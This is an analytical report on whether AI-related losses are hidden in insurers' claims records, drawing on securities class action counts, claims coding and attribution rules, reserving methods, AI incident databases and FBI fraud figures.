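*Duolingo Securities Class Action (DUOL)* (Levine, 2026) describes one example, a suit against the language-learning company Duolingo. Investors allege that Duolingo hid how heavier advertising, pressure to buy subscriptions and rapidly produced AI content were slowing growth in its daily users. They point to three falls in the share price, and the proposed class covers people who bought shares between 2 May 2025 and 26 February 2026. When Levine wrote in October 2026, the federal court in western Pennsylvania had not certified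 a class. Investors who want to lead the case have until 7 December to apply, and a judge normally considers dismissal only after choosing who will lead.

AI content is only one of the three things that allegedly put users off. As with the retailer's outage, the insurers would not have to work out how much of any settlement was due to AI.

Claims can also arise from another company's AI. Investors in Reddit allege that it played down the effect of Google's AI-generated search summaries, which were answering people's questions without sending them to Reddit. An insurer that asked only about Reddit's own AI systems would have missed this risk.

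The Reddit suit is one of 87 AI-related securities suits that the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA) found for 2021 to March 2026. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) sorts them by allegation, and most fall into several categories. Only 37 allege AI washing, and 24 allege inadequate warnings about AI risks, as in the Reddit case. The largest category, with 67 suits, covers misleading statements about demand for AI products, the company's ability to sell them, or their effect on its results. Forty of those 67 do not allege AI washing.

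A count of AI suits can include cases that don't allege a fault in an AI system, which affects what an insurer can learn from it. Investors in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, say that it understated the risk of relying on a single data-centre supplier. They could win without showing that an AI system made a mistake. By contrast, investors who sued the lender Upstart in April 2026 say that its managers knew an AI model for assessing loans was badly calibrated, according to National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026).

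### Do 7, 16 and 22 form one series?

Allianz Commercial says in its release that investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the US in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 "as of August". It describes this as an upward trajectory that shows no sign of slowing. However, Hinton reports that the 2023 and 2025 figures come from Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that compiles its figures with Stanford Law School, while the 2026 figure comes from The D&O Diary.

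Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts a suit as AI-related if it passes two tests. The company must develop AI models, make products used in AI infrastructure, or use AI models in its business. The allegations must also relate to AI, including undisclosed risks from using it. Machine learning and self-driving cars both qualify. The D&O Diary says its own tallies "differ slightly" from Cornerstone Research's but does not identify the suits that account for the difference.

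Differing definitions seem to explain some of the gap. Cornerstone Research counted 15 suits by the end of June, and The D&O Diary worked out that the suit against Wix on 24 July would be the 16th on that count. Reaching 22 by the end of August would have taken six more suits in about five weeks, when the pace of the first half of the year would have produced about three.

Other researchers get different totals. The table includes CRA's totals and those that the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports from the consultancy NERA.

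| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 (January to June) |
| CRA | 9 | 23 | 21 | 7 (January to March) |
| NERA, from Alston & Bird | – | – | 17 | 18 (January to June) |
| The D&O Diary, from Hinton | – | – | – | 22 (January to August) |

Allianz Commercial leaves out the figure for 2024. Cornerstone Research counted 15 suits that year, so almost all of the rise between 2023 and 2025 came in 2024. The number barely changed in 2025, and by CRA's count it fell slightly.

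Cornerstone Research and NERA each found roughly as many AI suits in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Cornerstone Research doubles its count of 15 to get an annual pace of 30, but that could easily be too high. *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*, also from Cornerstone Research, shows 12 AI suits in the first half of 2025 and only four in the second. Doubling the first-half count would have predicted 24 suits that year, when the total was 16.

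The three numbers do not form a single series, although they correctly show a rise. Cornerstone Research's own figures of 7 in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in half of 2026 would have been a better choice. They show a jump in 2024, little change in 2025, and possibly a second jump in 2026.

### The complaint names AI

Researchers can produce these counts because plaintiffs have to put their allegations in writing. CRA searched court records for terms such as "machine learning" and "large language model", and its staff then read the complaints they found. An insurer could do the same with its own D&O files, since it normally receives the complaint when the company gives notice of the claim.

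Allianz Commercial is therefore right that AI losses can be labeled as D&O losses, but this shouldn't count as evidence that insurers cannot find them, since they can still be found by searching the claims. It is much harder to identify AI's role in the phishing emails behind cyber claims.

Suits found by a word search still have to be read carefully. For *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026), the consultancy Secretariat started with a Stanford list of 53 AI suits filed up to mid-2025 and removed seven, including one against the company SoundHound AI, because they contained no allegations specific to AI.

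The published counts cover class actions, so they also miss some claims. CRA expressly excludes derivative suits, which PropertyCasualty360 says often accompany AI class actions. A D&O insurer may therefore have more AI claims than the class action figures suggest.

### Why a filing is not a payment

How much an insurer pays can depend heavily on whether a judge dismisses the case, and a count of filings doesn't show this. In an invented example, two companies each have a US$5 million retention and a US$50 million limit, and each loses US$2 billion in market value after bad news about its AI. The first spends US$4 million on lawyers and gets the case against it dismissed. That is less than the retention, so its insurer pays nothing. The second spends US$6 million on lawyers and settles for US$30 million, so its insurer pays the US$31 million above the retention.

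Bloomberg Industry Group's *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (2026) has the most relevant evidence on outcomes. It states that AI suits settle more often than other securities suits and that judges dismiss them less often. If this is right, an AI filing is more likely than an average one to cost an insurer money. The claim warrants caution, however, because BFA, a law firm that represents investors, has a copy of the article on its website, where it is good advertising for such suits. The sample is also small and recent. Cornerstone Research counted 57 AI suits from 2020 to 2025, more than half of them in the last two years, and many are probably still undecided.

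Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that dismissals of securities suits fell slightly in the first half of 2026, while settlements rose in both number and value. Both trends are bad for D&O insurers, but the figures do not separate AI suits from other securities suits.

Some recent rulings have favoured companies instead. In May 2026 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a suit against the clothing retailer Gap, whose investors said it had warned of a risk that had already come true. According to Cornerstone Research's summary, the judges distinguished "ubiquitous risks in the industry" from more specific ones. A company accused of hiding harm from AI could similarly argue that every investor already knew AI threatened its industry. The ruling doesn't bind the courts hearing the Duolingo and Reddit cases, and it may well not cover something as specific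 as a sharp fall in visitors from Google.

The investor losses that accompany these suits don't show how much insurers will pay, either. According to Cornerstone Research, AI suits made up 13% of the main securities filings in the first half of 2026 but accounted for US$385 billion, or 73%, of the fall in market value at the end of the class periods. The firm warns that this measure is not an estimate of damages, because share prices also react to news unrelated to the lawsuit. If each of the 15 AI suits cost insurers US$100 million, Allianz Commercial's figure for a serious case, the total would be US$1.5 billion, or about 0.4% of the US$385 billion.

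Any payments by insurers will come long after the suits are filed. CRA lists an earlier suit against Upstart that began in 2022, in which investors filed an amended complaint as recently as September 2025. Snape (2026), in *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?*, reports that Nelson Kefauver of the insurer Intact Specialty says the costs of AI litigation could take years to emerge. Most of the cost of the 2026 suits is therefore still to come, which gives some support to Allianz Commercial's forecast of a future wave, at least for this line of insurance.

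### What 250 professionals expect

Allianz Commercial also cites a survey it conducted with The D&O Diary. The 250 respondents, from 25 countries, worked for insurers, brokers and companies that buy insurance. According to Hinton's account of the Allianz report, 86% of them expect AI-related claims to have a major impact on D&O insurance, and 92% think poor AI governance makes D&O claims more likely.

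The D&O Diary's *Industry Survey Results* (2026) gives a matching 85.6% for the first figure but 94% for the second, a difference of about five people that hardly matters. The two accounts also differ on which risk worries respondents most. In Allianz's, AI washing and data privacy tie, with 28% ranking each first. The D&O Diary puts spending on AI slightly ahead of both, but warns that the rankings were too close to support firm conclusions. Both could be correct if Allianz counted first places and The D&O Diary averaged all the rankings.

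The sample is a bigger problem because The D&O Diary invited its own readers to respond. People who follow a blog about D&O claims and choose to answer questions about AI are probably more worried about AI claims than their colleagues. As in the Risk Barometer, respondents didn't have to give an amount, so someone expecting a few more lawsuits and someone expecting a crisis could both have agreed.

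Among the insurers surveyed, 91.2% thought that a company's lack of openness about its AI should count against it when it applies for D&O cover, compared with 59.1% of brokers, whose clients would bear the consequences. All groups were divided on whether D&O policies need amending for AI, with 55.6% in favour overall and 44.4% against. One respondent doubted that insurers should change the wording before loss data and court decisions were available.

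## Why does AI seldom appear in claims records, and what would reveal it?

The loss data that this respondent wanted to wait for may be slow to arrive, because insurers designed their claims records to help handlers establish which policy applies, what happened and how much to pay. A record holds the line of business, the dates, the reserve, the payments and usually a cause-of-loss code, such as "phishing" or "system outage". If there is no code for AI, or the handler can pick only one code and chooses a more obvious cause, a database search for AI will miss the claim.

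Better claims codes would help identify AI losses that insurers have paid but recorded as something else. They would not reveal losses that have yet to reach an insurer or never will.

### Losses that insurers have already paid

Sometimes a claim file mentions AI but the code assigned to the claim doesn't. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* predicts that many AI incidents will "present as familiar claims", such as fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice. If a criminal clones a manager's voice and diverts the payroll, the handler will probably, and correctly, code the claim as payment fraud. The file would mention the cloned voice, but an analyst who only counts codes would miss it.

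In other cases the handler is never told that AI was involved. Hinton reports from the Allianz study that employees use public AI tools, or AI features built into ordinary software, without official approval. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot for a tax calculation and copies the wrong answer into a client's return. The claim file will contain the wrong calculation but no sign of where it came from, so reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the AI. The accountant has some reason to keep quiet, and someone using a built-in feature may not know that it relies on AI.

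An attacker's use of AI is even harder to establish because the evidence is on the attacker's computers, though investigators sometimes manage it. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes a criminal who used AI tools in early 2026 to break into more than 600 Fortinet network devices in at least 55 countries. The tools helped find exposed devices and exploit weak login details. Someone studying the whole campaign could see that one person was working at an unusual scale, but a claims handler dealing with a single victim would probably see only that an intruder had logged in with a weak password.

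AI may also be one of several causes. A handler who knows about AI's role might still record the outage or the theft instead, because it came first and the system accepts only one code.

In all these cases the insurer has paid the claim or set a reserve for it, so the loss is already in its accounts. Moving a €2 million payment from "phishing" to "AI" would not change the insurer's total losses. The missing label matters mainly for prices and forecasts. If AI is making phishing claims more expensive every year, an insurer that doesn't know the cause will still see the increase, but may attribute it to bad luck and charge too little for the next policy.

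### Losses that are missing from the claims data altogether

Some AI mistakes have already done harm that nobody has noticed or complained about. If a policy covers that harm, the insurer will have to pay for it later.

Other losses will cost insurers nothing because they fall below the policyholder's deductible. Laux and colleagues describe how Deloitte Australia refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report after an AI model had invented citations, experts and a legal quotation. They don't say whether Deloitte claimed on its insurance, but a firm of that size may well have a deductible larger than the fee. Such losses can add up. For example, if 200 companies each lose €40,000 to an AI error and each has a €50,000 deductible, they lose €8 million in total and insurers pay none of it.

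A company may also have no policy that covers the loss. Chubb points out that many crime policies do not cover a pure error, such as an AI tool in a finance department paying the wrong person. Laux and colleagues warn that a company may have no cover when its AI harms only the company itself.

According to Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*, one in five insurance professionals surveyed said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of the losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* attributes the same one-in-five figure to a 2026 survey by Gallagher, an insurance broker. Nearly half of the losses were therefore at least partly uninsured, although the figures don't show how much money that was. The real uninsured share could be higher, because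 insurance professionals are more likely to hear about a client's loss if the client tries to claim for it.

An estimate of what insurers owe should leave out uninsured losses. These losses are serious for the businesses that bear them, and Thomas Lillelund's phrase "true extent of exposures for businesses" is broad enough to include them, but they are not hidden inside insurance policies.

### How much of a loss counts as an AI loss?

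Even with a complete claims file, the size of an AI loss depends partly on the rule used to attribute losses to AI. In a hypothetical outage, loosely modelled on the retailer's, a platform fails for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that depends on it loses €10 million. The company would have lost €4 million with working fallback procedures, but it had none because it had handed the work to AI and stopped training staff to do it.

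| Rule | What the insurer records as AI loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating cause | The whole loss, but only if AI started it | €0 |
| Added cost | The part that would not have happened without the reliance on AI | €6 million |
| Any involvement | The whole loss, if AI played any part | €10 million |

Each rule has a use. An insurer whose database allows only one code per claim more or less has to use the initiating cause. The added cost is the most useful figure for a company deciding whether to pay for a fallback. Counting any involvement helps find claims that deserve a closer look, but is a poor measure of what AI cost.

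Policy wording can classify AI losses differently from claims records. Chubb tells buyers to ask whether their policies exclude claims "arising out of" algorithms even when AI is only one contributing cause. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, warns that a broad AI exclusion could let an insurer contest a claim for a loss caused mainly by human error. An insurer could therefore treat an outage as an AI loss when deciding whether to pay, but record it as an ordinary outage.

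The added-cost rule seems the fairest of the three, but the amounts it assigns to each cause can total more than the loss. Without the outage the company would have lost nothing, so the outage's added cost is the full €10 million. Relying on AI added €6 million. An insurer that reported both figures would attribute €16 million to the two causes, although the company lost only €10 million.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each cause adds across the possible orders in which the causes are introduced. If the outage comes first, it adds €4 million and the reliance on AI then adds €6 million. If the reliance comes first, it adds nothing by itself and the outage then adds €10 million. The averages are €7 million for the outage and €3 million for AI, which sum to €10 million. Few claims departments seem likely to adopt this method, but it gives a fourth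 defensible answer for the same loss.

With a €2 million deductible, the insurer pays €8 million for this outage and would have paid €2 million if the fallback had worked. The missing fallback therefore accounts for 75% of the insurer's payment, compared with 60% of the company's loss.

This would be an AI-dependency loss under Allianz Commercial's four categories, but the definitions in the release carried by LiveNews.co.nz don't specify whether to count €6 million or €10 million. Michael Daum's remark that dependence on AI contributed more than the original outage suggests he has something like the added-cost rule in mind. Any total that Allianz Commercial publishes will be hard to interpret unless it also states its counting rule.

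### What fifty confirmed claims could mean

An insurer can't work out how many AI claims it has from the number it has confirmed unless it also knows what share of them it detects. The total is the confirmed count divided by that share. Suppose an insurer has correctly confirmed 50 AI claims. Its files contain 100 if it detects half of them, and 1,000 if it detects 5%.

A rising count has the same weakness. If the insurer confirms 100 claims the following year, AI losses may have doubled, or its handlers may be identifying twice the share of them. The second explanation is quite plausible because the insurer has just set up a centre to look for AI claims.

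Handlers can also label claims as AI-related when they aren't. In a hypothetical book of 10,000 claims, 500 involve AI. If handlers wrongly label 1% of the other 9,500, they add 95 false AI claims. If they also detect half of the true cases, they label 345 claims in total, 250 of them correctly. If they detect only 5% of the true cases, they label 120 claims, 25 of them correctly.

An insurer can correct for both kinds of mistake if it knows how often each happens:

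true AI claims = (labels − false-positive rate × all claims) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the 120 labels, this gives (120 − 100) ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = 500, the correct total of hidden and confirmed cases. But when detection is poor, the result is extremely sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.2% instead of 1%, a book with no AI claims would also produce 120 labels.

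A low confirmed count alone therefore doesn't show whether the hidden total is large or small. Daum's iceberg comparison holds only if the detection rate is low. The argument that AI is hard to prove makes a low rate plausible but doesn't establish what the rate is. For the same confirmed count, the total number of cases would be ten times larger if a twentieth of them were detected than if half were.

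Hidden claims may also be smaller than confirmed ones, because insurers investigate expensive claims more thoroughly. Suppose the 50 confirmed claims cost €2 million each on average and the 950 missed ones cost €50,000 each. The insurer has missed 95% of the claims but only about a third of the total cost, €47.5 million out of €147.5 million. This pattern isn't certain, because a chatbot's mistake can also go unnoticed in a large negligence claim. But the number of hidden AI claims doesn't by itself show how much they cost.

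### Claims that arrive late

A company usually reports a fire within days. Liability claims take longer, because somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the policyholder and demand compensation. Allianz relied on this delay when it said in its July article that losses "tend to lag behind adoption", but it gave no figures for it.

The type of insurance determines which policy pays for a late claim. Product liability policies often work on an occurrence basis, so the policy in force when the injury happened pays, even if the victim sues three years later. By then the insurer has collected the premium and can't change the terms. Professional indemnity and D&O policies normally work on a claims-made basis, so the policy in force when the claim is made pays. An insurer that expects more claims can therefore raise the price or add an exclusion at the next renewal.

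In the wave of claims that Daum predicts, some product liability claims would fall on policies that insurers have already sold, but many professional indemnity and D&O claims would fall on policies they have yet to sell. Those later losses aren't hidden in existing policies.

Insurers set aside money for harm that has happened but that nobody has reported yet. Actuaries call these claims incurred but not reported, or IBNR. They often estimate them with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that new claims will arrive at the same pace as old ones. The table shows an invented line of business, as of the end of 2026, whose claims all arrive within three years.

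| Year of accident | Reported by end of first year | By end of second year | By end of third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 2025 | 110 | 176 | 220 (estimate) |
| 2026 | 120 | 192 (estimate) | 240 (estimate) |

The actuary compares the years that have both figures. Between the end of the first year and the end of the second, reported claims grew from 210 to 336, a factor of 1.6. Between the second and the third, they grew from 160 to 200, a factor of 1.25. Multiplying the 176 claims for 2025 by 1.25 gives 220, so 44 are yet to be reported. Multiplying the 120 claims for 2026 by both factors gives 240, so 120 are yet to be reported. The insurer should expect 164 unreported claims in total, and at an average of €50,000 each it would set aside €8.2 million.

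The calculation uses every claim in the line, whether or not a handler has labelled it as AI. The estimate therefore already includes AI claims that arrive at the usual pace, so an insurer that doesn't recognise AI in its claims won't necessarily be short of money.

AI claims may arrive at a different pace from other claims, which would make the standard method's estimate wrong. In the example, insurers normally hear about half of a year's claims by the end of the first year. Suppose that 10 of the 120 claims reported for 2026 involve AI, and that only a fifth of AI claims arrive in the first year. The 110 ordinary claims will grow to 220 and the 10 AI claims to 50, for a total of 270. The standard method predicted 240, so the insurer has no reserves for the other 30.

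AI could also make claims arrive sooner. A chatbot that gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer may produce complaints within a week, and the shareholder's suit against Wix came about ten weeks after the bad news. If claims do arrive sooner, the old factors would be too high and the insurer would set aside too much. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, and it probably differs between lines of insurance.

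Estimating AI claims separately is harder still. If an insurer has received no AI claims for 2026, the chain-ladder method multiplies zero by 1.6 and 1.25 and predicts none. For thin data, actuaries can use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which starts from an expected total. If an insurer expects 30 AI claims from 2026 and half normally arrive after the first year, it reserves for 15 late claims even if it has seen none so far. This is more sensible than predicting zero, but for AI the expected total would be largely a judgement.

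A new AI label would also distort claims trends for a few years. Handlers would start applying it to claims that they would previously have filed under something else, so the number of labelled claims would rise even if nothing else had changed. An actuary who treated all of that rise as growth in AI losses would project too many future claims.

### Recording AI separately from the type of insurance

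Allianz is building a framework to track AI claims by cause of loss, according to Hinton, and wants it to cover every line of business. The main advantage is that a handler could record a claim as both D&O and AI-related. The company could then add up AI claims from all its lines, which is impossible if each line has its own codes.

To be useful, such a record would need to include at least AI's role, the strength of the evidence and the share of the loss attributed to AI. It would also need an "unknown" option. If handlers can answer only yes or no, many will answer no when they can't tell whether AI wrote a phishing email, and the database will seem to show that AI was absent.

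Filling in the entries would be cheap. At ten minutes per claim, 10,000 claims would take one person about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year. Most of the cost would come from finding out whether AI was involved. An insurer has little reason to pay for an extra forensic investigation if the result won't change what it owes. The framework will therefore mostly record what handlers already know, which should help with miscoded claims but do little to reveal undocumented AI use or attackers' tools.

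Laux and colleagues propose a grid that sets six families of AI events, such as faulty output, bad automated decisions and failures in the AI supply chain, against 11 types of policy. Each insurer marks the 66 squares as covered, excluded, or silent or unclear, according to its own policy wordings. The completed grid could help an insurer decide which files to search because it shows where claims could arise, though it doesn't show whether any have.

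Handlers would also have to make fine distinctions to use the families as claim codes. If an employee leaks company secrets through an unapproved chatbot, the event belongs in the family for legal and privacy problems if it was accidental, but with attacks if it was malicious. Laux and colleagues say the right answers about cover will be specific to each insurer, which is realistic but means that grids completed by different insurers may not be comparable.

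Adding up AI losses across the industry would require a shared code for them. ACORD (2026), the insurance industry's data standards body, addressed a related problem in July with an update for describing work that AI does inside insurance companies, such as sorting incoming claims. The update can help insurers record that AI processed a claim, which is different from recording that AI caused the loss.

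In London, insurers and brokers have been working on a standard claims record, which is meant to give firms consistent transaction data to exchange. The London Market Group's Data Council opened a 12-week consultation on the record's structure and fields on 26 November 2025 (Musselwhite, 2025, *LMG's Data Council launches consultation for Claims Core Data Record*). The wider programme follows an ACORD standard so that London's data will work with other markets' systems, according to Insurance Business' *London Market Group launches consultation on new Core Data Record for claims*. A common format could carry an AI code, but insurers would first have to agree on what the code meant.

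Judging by US experience, insurers may take a while to agree on how to record AI's role in claims. *APCIA Says Claims Data Standards in Works to Better Combat Criticism* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that US insurers lack consistent definitions and standard coding for how claims end. Their trade association is drafting a template for data on closed claims, after press reports that many claims go unpaid. Handlers normally know why a claim closed without payment but often don't know whether AI contributed to the loss, so AI's role will probably be harder to record consistently.

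### Asking customers and keeping logs

Insurers could also collect data on customers' AI use during underwriting, when they assess a customer and set the policy's terms. A survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, found that these insurers collect little such data at that stage.

Laux and colleagues say that an outside scan of a company's systems can show that it uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. An insurer would want to know how widely the company uses the model, which other systems the model can reach, and whether it helps staff or replaces them. The insurer could ask in a questionnaire, but they expect even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete, because companies change their use of AI so quickly. They favour more frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent. This recommendation suits CyberCube's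 business, and customers may not like an insurer watching their systems all year.

Even imperfect answers would let insurers compare customers who use AI with those who don't, which claims files can't do. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms that use AI for client work make 60 negligence claims in a year, and 1,000 similar firms that don't use it make 50. The extra 10 claims would suggest that AI was responsible for about a sixth of the first group's claims, even though nobody could identify which ones. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many lung cancers smoking causes.

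With numbers this small, a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance, so insurers would probably have to pool their data. Firms that use AI may also differ from other firms in size, clients or care. The comparison is getting harder to make as more firms adopt AI, because fewer remain to compare them with.

Logs are more direct evidence about a single claim. Chubb advises companies to log and monitor the use and output of AI tools "where feasible". A log could show that the accountant's wrong figure came from a chatbot, if the accountant used an approved tool rather than a private account on a phone. It would be less helpful in explaining the error because many models give no readable chain of reasoning, as Chubb also notes. An expert may therefore know exactly what a system did but be unable to show that a defect or carelessness caused it.

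Companies may hesitate to keep logs because they cost money to store, often contain personal data or trade secrets, and may end up in court as evidence against the company. If the policy has a broad AI exclusion, the insurer could also use the logs as proof to refuse a claim. Insurers that want to learn about AI losses would do better to reward customers for keeping logs, or at least promise not to use the logs to deny them cover.

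### Re-reading closed files

An insurer can get a first estimate of AI losses without waiting for new codes or better logs, by having trained people read a random sample of closed claims. The readers would need a written definition of AI involvement and a stated rule for dividing the loss. Two people should read each file separately, because how often they disagree shows how much the result depends on judgement.

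Suppose the insurer samples 400 of its 10,000 closed claims and the readers find AI in 20 of them, or 5%. Allowing for chance, the full 10,000 probably include between 300 and 750 such claims. If the original handlers had labelled only 4 of the 20 as AI, the insurer would also know that its normal process catches about a fifth of what a careful reader can find, which is the detection rate missing from the iceberg argument. At three hours per file, the two readers would need 2,400 hours in total to review the sample.

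Analysts have found other new risks within existing claims categories. *Lower claims volume in 2025 masks shifting risks from emerging trends*, from the insurance data supplier Verisk, reports that commercial motor claims linked to gig work, such as food delivery, rose by 96% between 2021 and 2025 and now make up 10% of commercial motor claims. Insurers had not created a separate line for gig workers' accidents. AI is harder to identify in claims because a company may not know that its software used AI, whereas a driver usually knows they were delivering a meal.

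A sample of claims files would therefore give a minimum estimate of AI-related losses. It would find the miscoded claims and some of those with several causes, but it would miss an accountant's unrecorded use of a chatbot, most use of AI by criminals, and claims that haven't been filed yet. Still, only insurers can do this work for many kinds of loss. Laux and colleagues say that confidential settlements keep most recent accidents with factory robots and similar machines out of public view.

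## Do outside records of AI harm support the warning?

People without access to insurers' files have to look for AI losses in public records. Allianz Commercial's November report cites several, including counts of incidents and lawsuits and an FBI figure for fraud. The people who compiled them were not trying to measure insurance claims. An insurer pays for an event only if it causes a loss that a policy covers and that exceeds the deductible, and many events in these records don't meet those conditions.

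### What the incident counts include

The release in LiveNews.co.nz cites figures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They list 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, a rise of 153% in two years.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, its researchers classify reports from the AI Incident Database, which a separate group, the Responsible AI Collaborative, maintains. Experts and members of the public submit the reports, and the Collaborative reviews them. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) says the database covers alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which AI is implicated. That includes incidents that insurance probably would not have covered, such as Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because of its racist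 and sexist tweets.

Mylius's tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), then uses a language model to sort the reports in two steps. The model first summarises an incident, lists the harms and assigns a type of risk. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each harm without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had contributed to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These errors affect the breakdown by type and severity but not the totals of 179, 307 and 453, which depend on what people submit.

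People mostly hear about AI incidents from the news, so more coverage probably leads to more submissions. Like an insurer's count of confirmed AI claims, the count of incidents can rise because people report a larger share of cases, and nobody knows how much that share has changed. The MIT researchers warn of sampling bias and call the patterns in their data "indicative".

The count for a single year also varies by source. *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (Wanyoike, 2025) gives 233 for 2024, a figure from the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Index Report, well below the 307 that Allianz Commercial cites. Some of the difference may be 2024 incidents that people submitted later, in which case the 453 for 2025 will grow too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a tracker that collects reports mostly automatically. It added about 330 a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption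 Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That is almost 4,000 a year, nearly nine times the MIT count.

The mix of incidents matters more to an insurer than the total. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. While the total rose, the share that the classifier attributed to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Those failures are the closest match to what Allianz Commercial calls direct AI losses. TIME reports that malicious use has grown the most, eightfold since 2022.

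Much of the increase therefore comes from people using AI to deceive or humiliate others. A fabricated video can seriously harm a private person without giving any company an insurance claim, though crime insurance may cover fraud against a company. Most of the recent malicious incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* are frauds, scams or targeted attacks on people, and hardly any are cyberattacks. This is a large gap, because Michael Daum's argument about hidden AI losses is strongest for cyber losses. Daum says claims files don't show AI's role because victims cannot see what tools an attacker used. Journalists cannot see them either, which may explain why the tracker has so few cyberattacks.

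The MIT figures are decent evidence that people report more AI harm than they used to, and the harm itself has probably grown too. But the figures do not support a forecast that insured losses will rise at a similar rate.

### Who is being sued?

Artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers by mid-2026, according to Hinton's account of the Allianz report. A manufacturer or law firm that only uses a chatbot is not a party to these cases, so they are little evidence of losses under that company's policies.

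Even the developers' insurers may not bear much of the cost. According to the economics site EconoFact, some AI companies that could not buy enough insurance have considered setting aside investors' money to pay for litigation. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds towards a US$1.5 billion settlement, although it is unclear how much. The settlement is 15 times the US$100 million that Allianz Commercial suggests for a serious case, but the loss is not hidden, and Anthropic may be paying much of it.

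*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), published in the insurance press on 1 October 2026, reports on a broader study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. These figures almost certainly come from *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published on 16 September. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) gives the same two totals for the RAND report, and RAND's main results match Sellers' headline. The two articles therefore almost certainly rely on the same data.

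RAND's incidents are not independent of MIT's either, because both come from the AI Incident Database. RAND looked only at public incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Of these 713 incidents, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, leaving 114 for all other kinds combined. RAND also cautions that incidents in such databases are not fully confirmed.

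The lawsuits came from a different source, the Database of AI Litigation. In 150 of the 249 suits (60%), the plaintiffs alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by developers. The other 99 cover everything else, including harm from a model's output. According to Sellers' article, companies that use AI rather than build it "barely register in the data yet".

Another count could include more ordinary companies. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* cites a report that found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% and copyright claims 11.2%, or roughly 160 suits together, which is close to RAND's 150. The report has about 540 other suits, more than five times RAND's 99, and ordinary companies would mostly appear among these other suits. About 70 of the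 540 were personal injury claims linked to privacy violations and the misuse of personal data.

Public records might miss claims against ordinary users of AI. When an accountant's AI-assisted advice costs a client money, the client complains to the accountant, whose insurer may settle before anybody goes to court. If the client does sue, the complaint will allege negligence and need not mention AI. If it doesn't, a researcher searching court records for AI would miss the case, though the same search would find a shareholder's suit over AI washing.

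Insurers do seem to be seeing some of these cases. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters of lawyers' professional indemnity insurance have noticed AI claims emerging, and that losses are rising as the profession adopts AI, though they could be rising for other reasons too. This supports Allianz Commercial's warning better than the 115 intellectual property cases do, because it concerns ordinary users of AI and comes from people who see claims.

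### The FBI's US$893 million

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. For 2025, it listed AI-related complaints separately for the first time, reporting 22,364 of them and more than US$893 million in losses, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Losses from all complaints were about US$20.9 billion, so AI-related complaints accounted for 4.3% of reported losses.

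A complaint gets the AI label only if the person filing it mentions AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI says the true number could be higher, and many victims do not realise that AI played a part. Fraud that did not involve AI can also get the label. Someone who lost money to a scheme promising profits from an AI trading program might well mention AI, even if the fraudsters had no such program and wrote every message by hand.

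Investment fraud made up US$632 million, or 71%, of the US$893 million in AI losses. Its victims are mostly individuals investing their own savings, and a company's crime policy does not cover them. People aged 60 and over reported US$352 million of the total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The two amounts overlap, so they can't be added, but both indicate that households bore most of the loss.

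The category most relevant to insurers is business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. It accounted for US$30.3 million of AI-labelled losses, about 3% of the total. IC3 puts all losses from business email compromise in 2025 at US$3 billion, so victims connected only 1% of those losses with AI, compared with 7% for investment fraud.

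That difference may depend more on whether victims can detect AI than on how often criminals use it. An investor may have watched a suspicious video of a celebrity, whereas a finance department that paid a false invoice has only an email to examine. The 1% is therefore probably too low, but the FBI's data cannot show by how much.

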